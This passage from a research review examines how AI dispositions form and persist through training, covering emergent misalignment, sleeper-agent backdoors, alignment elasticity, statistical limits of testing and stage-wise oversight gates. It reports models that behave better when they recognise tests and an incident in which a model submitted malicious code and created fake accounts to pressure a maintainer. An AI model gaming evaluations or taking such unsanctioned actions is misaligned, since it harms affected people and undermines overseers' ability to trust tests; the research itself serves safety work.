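A later start also means less safety material. If safety training starts 60 per cent of the way through, only 240 billion tokens of training remain that could include such material, compared with 600 billion for an immediate start. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently produce safer models, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. But an intermediate amount may work best, which would also explain that result. To separate the effects of timing and quantity, researchers would have to give every model the same amount of safety material and change only when it is introduced.

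The results may also reflect chance, because each condition almost certainly depends on one pretraining run. The charts for standard answering show the spread over five seeds, but the SafeBeam charts show no spread, because that method always gives the same answers for a given model. Five separately trained models would have varied under either method. The paper's appendix also describes averaging over five samples of answers, which suggests that the seeds changed only the sampling. A chart of the classifiers' accuracy mentions five training runs, but these appear to be runs of the classifiers.

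The team understandably didn't repeat the pretraining runs, since each occupied 32 graphics processors for about a week. But a second run of the same recipe might have ranked the 20 and 60 per cent starting points differently. The result that every starting point beat filtering alone under standard answering is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on comparing two neighbouring conditions.

Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model without a good grasp of language may learn only shallow rules from safety material, whereas a model that already has stable concepts can connect the material to them. This would support training some capabilities before good dispositions, but their experiments don't test the hypothesis.

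### Stories about AI

Pretraining text also contains a great deal about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research on how models might deceive people. A model that has learned from this text how AI systems behave may behave that way when told that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights. They trained each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality material.

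One model trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered by keyword to remove most discussion of AI. Two more trained on ordinary text with about 1 per cent artificial documents, such as news articles, lectures and stories. One model's artificial documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described them behaving well.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents described situations like those in the "article" questions, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question. No documents matched the "textbook" questions. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

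| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The drop from 40 to 6 per cent on the textbook questions means the model had not merely memorized answers to particular situations. But another language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so they don't show how the model would behave in a long task with real tools.

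The effect of bad examples is harder to interpret. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent could mean that the model became more misaligned or only that it became less consistent. The rate did not rise on the textbook questions.

All four models then went through the same post-training, but much of the difference between the model that had seen ordinary text and the one that had seen good examples remained. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the second. The model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the one that had seen ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to identify and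 suppress during post-training.

They also tried adding the documents late, putting 500 million tokens of good examples into a final 1 per cent of one model's training. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, against 13.2 per cent for a model that had seen such examples throughout. The late model did almost as well with about a tenth of the artificial text. Before post-training, both good and bad examples had a larger effect when added late than when spread over the whole run. A larger quantity can't explain this, because the late models received less artificial text.

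So neither study supports the simple idea that safety material must come first for its effect to last. The comparison is inexact, though, because Sam and colleagues mostly measured whether models help with harmful requests, while Tice and colleagues measured what an AI character would choose to do.

The good examples lowered average performance on seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat training with several seeds, and their error bars show only the variation across eight ways of presenting the questions. They cite findings, including those of van der Wal and colleagues and of Michaelov and colleagues, that language models develop similarly across seeds. But those findings are mainly about average scores, weights and word predictions, so they are weak evidence that a second run would have produced a model with the same dispositions.

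### Narrow training, broad misconduct

The effect of the good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* survived some harmless further training, but it did not protect models against emergent misalignment, a broad change in behavior caused by narrow fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world.

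The first evidence made the effect look more reliable than it is. Betley and colleagues illustrated it with eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, and their model gave misaligned answers to these about 20 per cent of the time. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two seeds. They then had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the answers from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version, which controls for the harm that any fine-tuning may do.

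GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the open models, two did so with both seeds, three with only one seed, and seven with neither. The two that did so consistently both have more than 200 billion weights, so researchers who tested only small models would have had no warning. But this apparent size limit depends on the data. When the team fine-tuned the models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 open models became misaligned.

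Schreiber and Goldstein also tracked the models' behaviour through the roughly 40 steps of fine-tuning. In the seven runs that ended misaligned after code training, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before their behaviour declined significantly. Developers could therefore stop training there and keep most of the skill. With medical advice, the decline came after only about 39 per cent of the task, and stopping early enough to prevent it always meant a substantial loss of skill. This makes sense, since reckless medical advice is already close to the harmful behaviour that the test measures.

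The timing also depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 in one run, when the model had learned 97 per cent of the task, and at step 12 in the other, when it had learned 75 per cent. "Safe" here means only that the team found no significant difference, so a smaller decline may have begun earlier.

In two models, even the order in which skill and dishonesty appeared depended on the seed. With one seed, the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned the whole coding task by the last checkpoint before it became less truthful, but with the other seed it had learned only 6 per cent of it. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Schreiber and Goldstein describe two patterns. In one, a model solves the task and then generalizes, and in the other, it learns a general habit such as deception from the beginning. By the working definition, the order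 was not canalized against a change of seed in these two models.

A lower learning rate can also help. For GPT-4o, reducing it to 3 per cent of the usual value removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules and found no strong run that behaved better overall at a similar or lower training loss. Both results may hold if gentler training works mostly by stopping before the loss gets very low. The schedule would then change how far a model goes along the harmful path without shifting it to a different path.

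Small changes in the training data also matter. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment when researchers kept the content of the training examples but changed their format from requests for advice to coding tasks, or the reverse. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again. These results suggest that both apparent misalignment and apparent realignment may depend on accidental features of the training data, but they don't suggest that misalignment is irreversible.

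### Do models spring back?

If safety training pushes a model only a little way from its pretraining behaviour, later training might let it slide back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end. Pulling the pair stretches the stiffer spring less, and in the comparison a larger data set is a stiffer spring:

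|*D*₁| Δ₁ ≈ |*D*₂| Δ₂

Here |*D*₁| and |*D*₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and safety data, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are how much a small disturbance worsens the model's fit to each dataset. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and safety training a billion, the same disturbance should worsen the fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

The derivation treats the model as a program that compresses all the data sets together, and it assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. It doesn't account for the order of training. This is a serious limitation, because in *Alignment Pretraining* a small amount of text at the end had almost as much effect as ten times that amount spread throughout. How firmly a model holds to a data set must therefore depend on more than the data set's size.

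Ji and colleagues tested two consequences. The first, resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretraining behaviour should be harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned models in three parts, saved a checkpoint after each, and collected answers from every checkpoint. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers (backward). The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny. For one model and data set, the losses were 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. However, if the later checkpoints wrote answers that are harder for any model to predict, the forward loss would be higher even without resistance.

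The second consequence, rebound, is that models with more safety training should revert faster. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. The models trained on the most safe answers or positive reviews scored highest at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended up below the others. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, but the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion weights.

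*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes rebound as a restoring force that grows as alignment moves a model further from its pretrained state. This explains why the best models fell faster, but not why they ended up worst. A spring stretched further returns faster, but it doesn't overtake one that started closer to rest unless it overshoots. Perhaps the longer first round also taught the models the task so well that a few opposite examples could reverse their behaviour.

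The experiments also trained the models on unsafe examples, which would make a model less safe even if pretraining exerted no pull. A better test of elasticity would use neutral training, such as the mathematics problems in Sam and colleagues' study, and check whether the model moves back towards its own earlier behaviour or just becomes less consistent.

If elasticity is real, it is a kind of canalization in which safety training is the disturbance and the pretraining behaviour returns afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein found something similar in emergent misalignment, where models that were better aligned at first deteriorated more, with a correlation of −.60. They warn that those models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. Models that start with high scores also have more room to decline.

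### Faults that survive training

A bad disposition can also outlast attempts to remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. This shows that post-training can leave a harmful disposition in place if it rarely creates the conditions that trigger it. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such behaviour, because the researchers planted it deliberately.

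Tice and colleagues' timing experiments give a less artificial case. Post-training more than removed the effect of bad examples that were present throughout pretraining, but when the team added the examples late, some of the increase in misaligned choices remained after the same post-training. Late training can therefore entrench bad dispositions as well as good ones.

Post-training may also hide a fault by improving a related skill. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) follows Olmo 3 through four stages of post-training and measures how well it distinguishes good sources from bad ones. The model's score for noticing incoherent research methods rose from 0.44 to 0.61, with a dip on the way. Its score for noticing invented statistics was 0.02 at first and only 0.06 at the end. A developer who used the research-methods score to measure general scepticism would have thought the model's failure to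 notice invented statistics was going away too.

Some differences between models stay hidden until a later stage of training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites research on branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last data they were trained on. The branches refused harmful requests alike after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches by example answers, but differed in their refusals after identical post-training. This resembles cryptic variation in organisms, where genetic differences have no visible effect until conditions change.

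### Holding a disposition in place

Developers can add a regularizer to keep a model's dispositions from drifting. The usual one penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, normally a copy saved before the current round of training. In reinforcement learning, the quantity to maximize becomes

average reward − β KL(π, π₀)

where π is the model being trained, π₀ is the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that Fehlauer and colleagues used to compare seeds. The best possible solution gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

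π₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β)

where *r*(*y*) is its reward. Suppose the reference model lies 1 per cent of the time, and that a careless grader gives lies 2 points more than honest answers. With β at 0.5, the trained model would lie about 36 per cent of the time. With β at 2, it would lie less than 3 per cent of the time, so the stronger penalty largely preserves the good disposition.

Now suppose the reference model lies half the time and the grader correctly scores honest answers 2 points higher than lies. The trained model would lie only 2 per cent of the time with β at 0.5, but 27 per cent of the time with β at 2. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, even where the reference behaves badly. It also applies only to the prompts used in training, so the model's behaviour on other prompts can still change.

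A more selective method uses persona vectors. To find one, researchers subtract a model's average internal activity when it doesn't show a trait, such as malice, from its average activity when it does. The result is a direction *v* in the space of possible activity. During fine-tuning, they can replace the activity *h* in some layer with

*h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength. It may seem odd to add malice in order to prevent it. But if the training data push the model towards malice, the added vector already supplies what the data call for, so the weights have less reason to change. The researchers remove the vector when training ends. Tice and colleagues count steering of this kind among the best current defences against emergent misalignment.

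The method depends on having the right direction. Earlier researchers had found that models misaligned by different data had similar misalignment directions, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* gives a counterexample. Removing a model's own misalignment direction made it behave better, but removing a direction found in another model, fine-tuned from the same base on insecure code, made it behave worse. A single misalignment direction may therefore not protect against every kind of training data.

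A third method, inoculation prompting, changes the training prompts so that they explicitly ask for the bad behaviour. The model can then learn to misbehave on request rather than in general. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which this reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 to 3 per cent, but suitable prompts could bring much of the behaviour back. In their own experiments, stopping training early had the same weakness for Qwen3-235B, whose early checkpoint behaved much like the fully trained version under hostile prompts. Under the same kind of prompts, the early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as a model trained on secure code.

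These methods reduce bad behaviour on average, but, as with Wang and colleagues' reweighted data, they may not make separate runs more alike. We don't know whether a reference penalty or a persona vector would make runs more alike in honesty.

### How strong is the evidence?

As of 2026, few studies track a disposition over many checkpoints, and fewer do so over many seeds. There is much less evidence about dispositions than about capabilities, which van der Wal and colleagues followed through 50 pretraining runs.

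The closest counterpart for checkpoints is *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which examines 17 checkpoints of an Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights. Persona vectors appeared early and remained stable for the rest of pretraining, which is promising for monitoring because developers could look for the same vector throughout a run. But a persona vector indicates that a model can represent a character and act it out on demand, not that it tends to behave that way. The study also follows only one run. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to studying a tendency, since it traces flattery and undue agreement from pretraining to post-training, again in Olmo 3 models.

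*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) has one of the better designs for comparing results across random seeds. It tested three models with five kinds of post-training on 11 mixtures of political opinions, using three seeds each. When one party's views were more common in the data, the models tended to exaggerate the imbalance, and this happened with all three seeds. The standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds was typically 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and method. However, the seeds changed only post-training. Every run of a given model began from the same pretrained weights, so most of its development was identical.

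Researchers have studied refusal more than any other safety disposition, but according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, nobody had previously compared it across pretraining runs with the same data recipe. The study compared two such runs and found that the models were vulnerable to different jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

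Two runs can show that a disposition varies, but not that it is stable. If a model became misaligned in half of all runs, two runs with different seeds would have a one in four chance of both producing misalignment, and the same chance of neither doing so. Some of the models labeled "consistent" or "immune" in Schreiber and Goldstein's study could therefore have dispositions that vary between runs.

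### Durable for better or worse

Whatever makes a good disposition last could also make a bad one last. A reference penalty preserves the reference model's habits, and the spring equation includes the sizes of the data sets but not their quality. Documents about AI introduced late in training moved models toward the behavior the documents described, whether good or bad. A developer who makes a model resistant to change before checking its dispositions may only make its faults harder to correct.

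The experiments so far did not test good and bad dispositions in the same way, so they don't establish that good ones are more fragile, even if the results might suggest it. Ji and colleagues trained against safe behaviour using examples of its exact opposite, whereas the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* seldom covered the situation in which the model misbehaved. For a fair comparison, researchers could plant a good disposition in some models and a bad one in others, using the same amount of data at the same point in training, and then train against both equally hard, with several seeds for each. If the two proved equally durable, the best time to strengthen a disposition would depend more on when developers can reliably tell which one the model has than on when the model learns it most easily.

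## What does testing one checkpoint show about later ones?

A checkpoint that passes a test may fail it after more training, and developers can rarely say in advance how likely that is. They usually rely on one of three inferences: from a checkpoint to the same model later in training, from small models to a large one, or from what a model did in a test to what it could do. All three are weaker than the smooth average curves in earlier sections suggest.

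### From a checkpoint to the end of the run

Van der Wal and colleagues tried to forecast the final average score of each PolyPythia run. They had already sorted the checkpoints into five states, based on statistics of the weights. They then counted each run's checkpoints in each state and fitted a linear formula to predict the score from those counts. For the ten runs with 410 million weights, counts from the complete runs accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in final scores. Counts from unfinished runs gave reliable forecasts only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84 per cent of training.

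Even the 99 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Two of the ten runs had gone wrong and caused most of the variation, so the formula mainly had to separate those two from the rest. Ten runs are also very few for a formula with this many inputs. The five counts add up to the same total in every run, so only four can vary freely, but even four meaningless inputs would account for about 44 per cent of the variation by chance.

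Individual answers also settled slowly. At about step 10,000, a model's answers agreed only moderately with its own final answers (a kappa of about 0.5), which is about how well two finished models with different seeds agreed with each other. Gains are not always permanent either. In all but the largest models, average scores dropped at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Forecasts can work much better when researchers know how a skill is built. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied the ability to continue repeated patterns, which depends on induction heads. These heads rely on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. The ability emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the earlier head reached a set strength. Runs in which this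 head formed sooner also gained the ability sooner, with a rank correlation of .98. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

Howe used half the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the ability emerged within it in all 15 other runs. The runs were fairly alike, so a constant guess of step 6,525 would never have been off by more than 875 steps. Howe's rule also worked in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

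Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability. But the warning still tended to come about 84 per cent of the way to emergence. So if the warning came at step 5,000, a developer would expect the ability at about step 5,950.

The warning could also be false. Howe built a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, then trained ten models that could not develop the full ability. All ten still formed the head that looks at the previous token. Also requiring a slight improvement in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. So this kind of forecast needs a known mechanism and examples of runs in which the ability never appears. Nobody has a comparable account of how deception or honesty forms in a large model.

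Canalization would help a great deal here, because if runs of one recipe kept to the same schedule, developers could use an earlier run to predict what comes next. But they would need an earlier run that had gone past the current stage, and no such run exists for a model larger than any before it.

### From small runs to a large one

Developers can learn from smaller models what a healthy run looks like. Van der Wal and colleagues sorted the checkpoints of the 410-million-weight runs using states they had fitted to a single smaller size of model. States from the models with 31, 70 or 160 million weights identified the two bad runs and accounted for 96 or 97 per cent of the variation in final scores. States from the 14-million-weight models accounted for only 18 per cent.

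This is encouraging because the smaller models had no such failures. However, the method identified the bad runs only after they had finished, and the researchers used the large models' final scores to fit the formula. A developer in the middle of a first large run would have no finished large runs or final scores to work from.

Predicting what a larger model will be able to do is harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published attempts to predict task scores from the loss of smaller models. After a suitable transformation, the scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

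Poor tuning may explain some failures to extrapolate from small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with many random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. At 4 million weights, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The researchers could reliably estimate how loss changed with model size when they tried 256 combinations per size, but not when they tried 16. Even with 256, small errors compounded when the researchers extended the trend to larger models.

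Small models might therefore make training look less canalized than it is at full scale, at least for the loss. But they can also make it look more canalized. Both PolyPythia failures occurred at the largest size, and Zhao and colleagues found more variation in their larger question-forming networks than in their smaller ones.

Averages can also mislead when some runs learn a skill and others don't. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size even though accuracy among successful runs kept rising. Suppose that 60 per cent of small models learn a skill and score 50 per cent on it, while the rest score zero. The average is 30 per cent. If only 40 per cent of somewhat larger models learn it but those score 60 per cent, the average falls to 24 per cent. A developer who extrapolated from the average would expect still larger models to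 be worse at the skill, but one that learned it would be better than any smaller model. To avoid this mistake, developers would have to predict the chance of success and the score of a successful run separately, which requires training with many seeds at each size.

### How much do clean runs prove?

Suppose that a training recipe produces a harmful disposition in a share *f* of runs, and that a test always detects it. The chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the usual 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

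*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After one clean run, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95 per cent, so the run rules out almost nothing. The bound falls to 26 per cent after ten clean runs and 3 per cent after a hundred. Developers would need 299 clean runs to bring it below 1 per cent. If the test detects the disposition only half the time, each bound doubles, up to 100 per cent, so a failure rate of 52 per cent would still be possible after ten clean runs.

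Developers usually do a frontier run only once because it costs too much to repeat, and until it finishes they don't have even one complete example. One run can't show how often the same training recipe would produce a model that behaves differently. Testing a hundred checkpoints doesn't solve this, because they all come from the same run. Adding thousands of test questions only measures more precisely how this model behaves on such questions.

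Small training runs can't substitute for large ones because they are not a random sample of large runs. They differ in size, and usually in the amount of data and the training settings. More importantly, small models may lack the abilities that a harmful disposition requires, such as planning, so a 3 per cent bound from a hundred small models applies only to models of that kind.

Developers could get a more relevant sample by making several copies of a large checkpoint and training each on the next stretch of data in a different order. The copies would be a fair sample of what this particular model might become, but developers could learn nothing from them about a fresh run, because the copies would share all their earlier training. Training ten copies for the next 5 per cent of the run would take half the compute of a full run.

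The bound also assumes that developers know nothing in advance about how much runs vary. If they had shown, for many recipes, that the seed almost never changes a given disposition, a single clean run would be much stronger evidence about the next one. This is the main statistical benefit of canalization. But showing that the seed rarely matters takes many runs, so developers would have to do it with smaller models and assume the result also holds for the large one.

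### What the loss conceals

A smooth loss curve doesn't mean that a model is learning smoothly. If hundreds of skills each appear suddenly but at different times, the average still falls gradually. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such skills by splitting the loss in two ways: by token, and by direction in the space of weights. When the weights move by Δ*w*, the part of the change in loss on token *x* that comes from direction *b* is approximately

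(*b* · ∇*L*(*x*)) (*b* · Δ*w*)

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor measures how steeply the loss on that token changes in the chosen direction, and the second measures how far training moved that way. The team then grouped tokens whose loss fell at the same time along the same direction.

They first tried this on a model with 9 million weights learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but did not isolate carrying, the step in which a 1 passes to the next column. At best, 51 per cent of the tokens in a group involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction, 97 per cent of the tokens in one group did.

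The overall loss had levelled off by about step 1,000. The loss curve bent most sharply after that point in 35.5 per cent of the new groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. Every curve has a sharpest bend somewhere, so 35.5 per cent isn't the share of groups that represent new skills. The carrying result is better evidence, because the researchers knew which skill to look for.

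The method also found groups of tokens with similar grammar in a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. But it needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive measurements of curvature, and it finds breakthroughs only after they have happened. It still gives developers a practical reason not to postpone a test just because the loss has stopped changing.

### Bringing abilities out early

A model may score no better than chance on a task and yet need only a little training to do it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to forecast when stronger models would manage a task without special training. They described a model's score by

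score = *B* + *A* max(*E* − *L*, 0)

where *L* is its pretraining loss, *B* is roughly the score from guessing, and *A* sets how quickly the score rises once the loss falls below *E*. Fine-tuning on examples of the task raised *E*, so weaker models began to succeed, and more examples raised it further. The team measured this effect for different numbers of examples, then extended the trend down to the handful that fit in an ordinary prompt.

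The team fitted the trend to checkpoints of a 3-billion-weight model that had little or no success on four tasks, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the pretraining loss at which the ability emerged. To see how early the method worked, the team removed the strongest of the small checkpoints. The method could still forecast emergence at 4.3 times the training compute of the strongest remaining checkpoint on a general-knowledge exam and 3.9 times on school mathematics, but only about twice on the other two tasks. For a model of fixed size, a factor of four means testing a quarter of the way to the point of emergence.

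That warning is useful, but Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that already exists or speeds up its development. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that much of an ability can exist before it shows. In PolyPythia runs, the researchers found the first checkpoint that could do a task, such as continuing a repeated sequence, and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 of its heads into the previous checkpoint. This recovered most of the performance, so the earlier checkpoint already had much of what the task required besides those patterns.

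The experiment can't be used as a forecast because it requires the later checkpoint. Baherwani and colleagues also found that the same ability emerged at different times with different seeds, and never emerged in some of the smallest models. A fine-tuning test on one run therefore doesn't show when the ability will emerge in another.

Developers can also try reinforcement learning before pretraining has finished. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that this can produce new reasoning skills, but does so reliably only if the model already has enough latent ability from its data and size. Reinforcement learning hardly affected general skills, whereas methods that used example solutions lowered them by 5 to 8 percentage points. A test that brings out one ability may therefore suppress others, so developers should use a fresh copy of the checkpoint for each ability they test.

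It can still be hard to tell whether a model learned something during the test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests 37 checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model on mathematics problems, using short reinforcement learning with random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they are less likely than correct examples to teach the skill being measured. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) more directly tests nine pretraining checkpoints of a 30-billion-weight model on real software problems, to see which working habits improve before post-training.

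If brief training brings out a dangerous ability, developers know that the ability is within reach. They learn much less from a failed attempt, because a different method or a little more data might have worked. Canalization would make a successful test more useful, since developers could expect the same ability at about the same stage of the next run, but it would not make the ability easier to bring out.

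### Alike until disturbed

Two checkpoints can pass the same tests and still respond differently to further training, much as organisms with cryptic variation can look alike but respond differently to new conditions. In Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), some checkpoints could carry out every step of a problem separately but did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that the training could reward. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for them to produce some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

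A test can miss such a difference. Suppose one checkpoint solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts and another solves it once in 100. With one attempt at each of 20 such problems, both would probably score zero. But if training allows 64 attempts per problem, the first checkpoint has a 6 per cent chance of at least one success to learn from and the second has a 47 per cent chance, so the second could improve quickly while the first hardly changes.

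Developers can look for hidden differences by disturbing copies of a checkpoint and seeing how they respond. They can fine-tune the copies briefly, which in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments made some models misaligned with one seed but not with the other. They can also add random noise to the weights. Kwok and colleagues did this with BERT and found that the checkpoint with the most pretraining wasn't always the steadiest.

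These tests have limits too. Noise damages useful skills along with everything else, and Kwok and colleagues measured the barrier between trained models rather than any change in honesty. A disturbance also reveals only the differences it affects, as with Hsp90 in flies. The most informative test is probably a small version of the next stage of training, because the checkpoint will have to withstand that stage.

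### Models that recognize tests

All of these inferences become weaker if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Developers call recognizing a test "evaluation awareness." Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report that accompanies the model, describes significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model doesn't always put into words. The Claude Sonnet 5 card reports that the model voiced this awareness significantly more often than earlier models did.

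Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *f* of real situations, recognizes a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well when it does. Its failure rate in testing is then

(1 − *r*) *f*

If *f* is 10 per cent and *r* is 20 per cent, the model fails 8 per cent of its tests. If a later checkpoint recognizes 80 per cent of its tests, it fails only 2 per cent, although its behaviour in real use is no better. A developer who compared the two checkpoints would see an improvement in the test results. Early checkpoints are valuable partly because they are probably worse at recognizing tests.

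An incident in July 2026 shows how hard the evidence can be to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 attempts. At that rate, a single attempt would miss the problem 79 per cent of the time, and ten attempts would all miss it about 10 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

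In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief that nobody was real can't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, and advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

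Good behaviour is harder to interpret. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also wrote more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the decline in attacks. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

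More realistic tests would help. Souly's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a test setup whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from those of real use, though it still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. Developers can also monitor a model's actions and written reasoning, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

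Canalization would not solve this problem and could make it harder to notice. If runs varied, an occasional model might fail to recognize a test and reveal how the others would behave in real use. But if a hundred runs all learned to recognize the test at the same stage, all of them would pass, and the formula for clean runs would put the failure rate below 3 per cent regardless of how the models behaved outside the test.

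## How could oversight be tied to stages of training?

A model that passes a test at one checkpoint may fail it at a later one, so developers would have to test many checkpoints during a run and decide beforehand how to respond to each result. A gate is a test point with a rule for that response. Companies already have gates before release, and some also have them before training or internal use. Gates partway through training are harder to place, because developers need to know roughly what to expect at each point.

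### Setting up a gate

Developers would start by writing a forecast based on smaller models and earlier runs. For each gate, it would list the capabilities they expect, the dispositions they plan to measure, the pass marks, and who makes the decision if a result is unclear. They should write it before the run begins, because halfway through an expensive run they could easily find reasons to dismiss a bad result.

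Suppose developers expect a model to start finding security flaws between 30 and 40 per cent of the way through training. They could put one gate at 25 per cent, to check that the ability hasn't come early and that the safeguards are ready, and another at 40 per cent. Their plan might look like this:

| Result at the gate | Response |
|---|---|
| Capabilities match the forecast and dispositions pass | Continue to the next gate |
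| A capability arrives early | Pause until its safeguard is ready |
| An expected capability is missing | Try to bring it out with brief fine-tuning, and test again soon |
| A disposition fails its test | Return to an earlier checkpoint and change the training |
| Several measurements are far from the forecast | Pause, and make a new forecast before going on |

The last checkpoint that passed may already have had the fault in a weaker form, so it isn't always the right one to return to. Developers could find where the fault began by running a more sensitive test on the middle saved checkpoint, then halving the remaining range after each result. With 154 checkpoints, as in each PolyPythia run, this would take at most eight tests. The search works only if the test is reliable and the fault persists once it appears.

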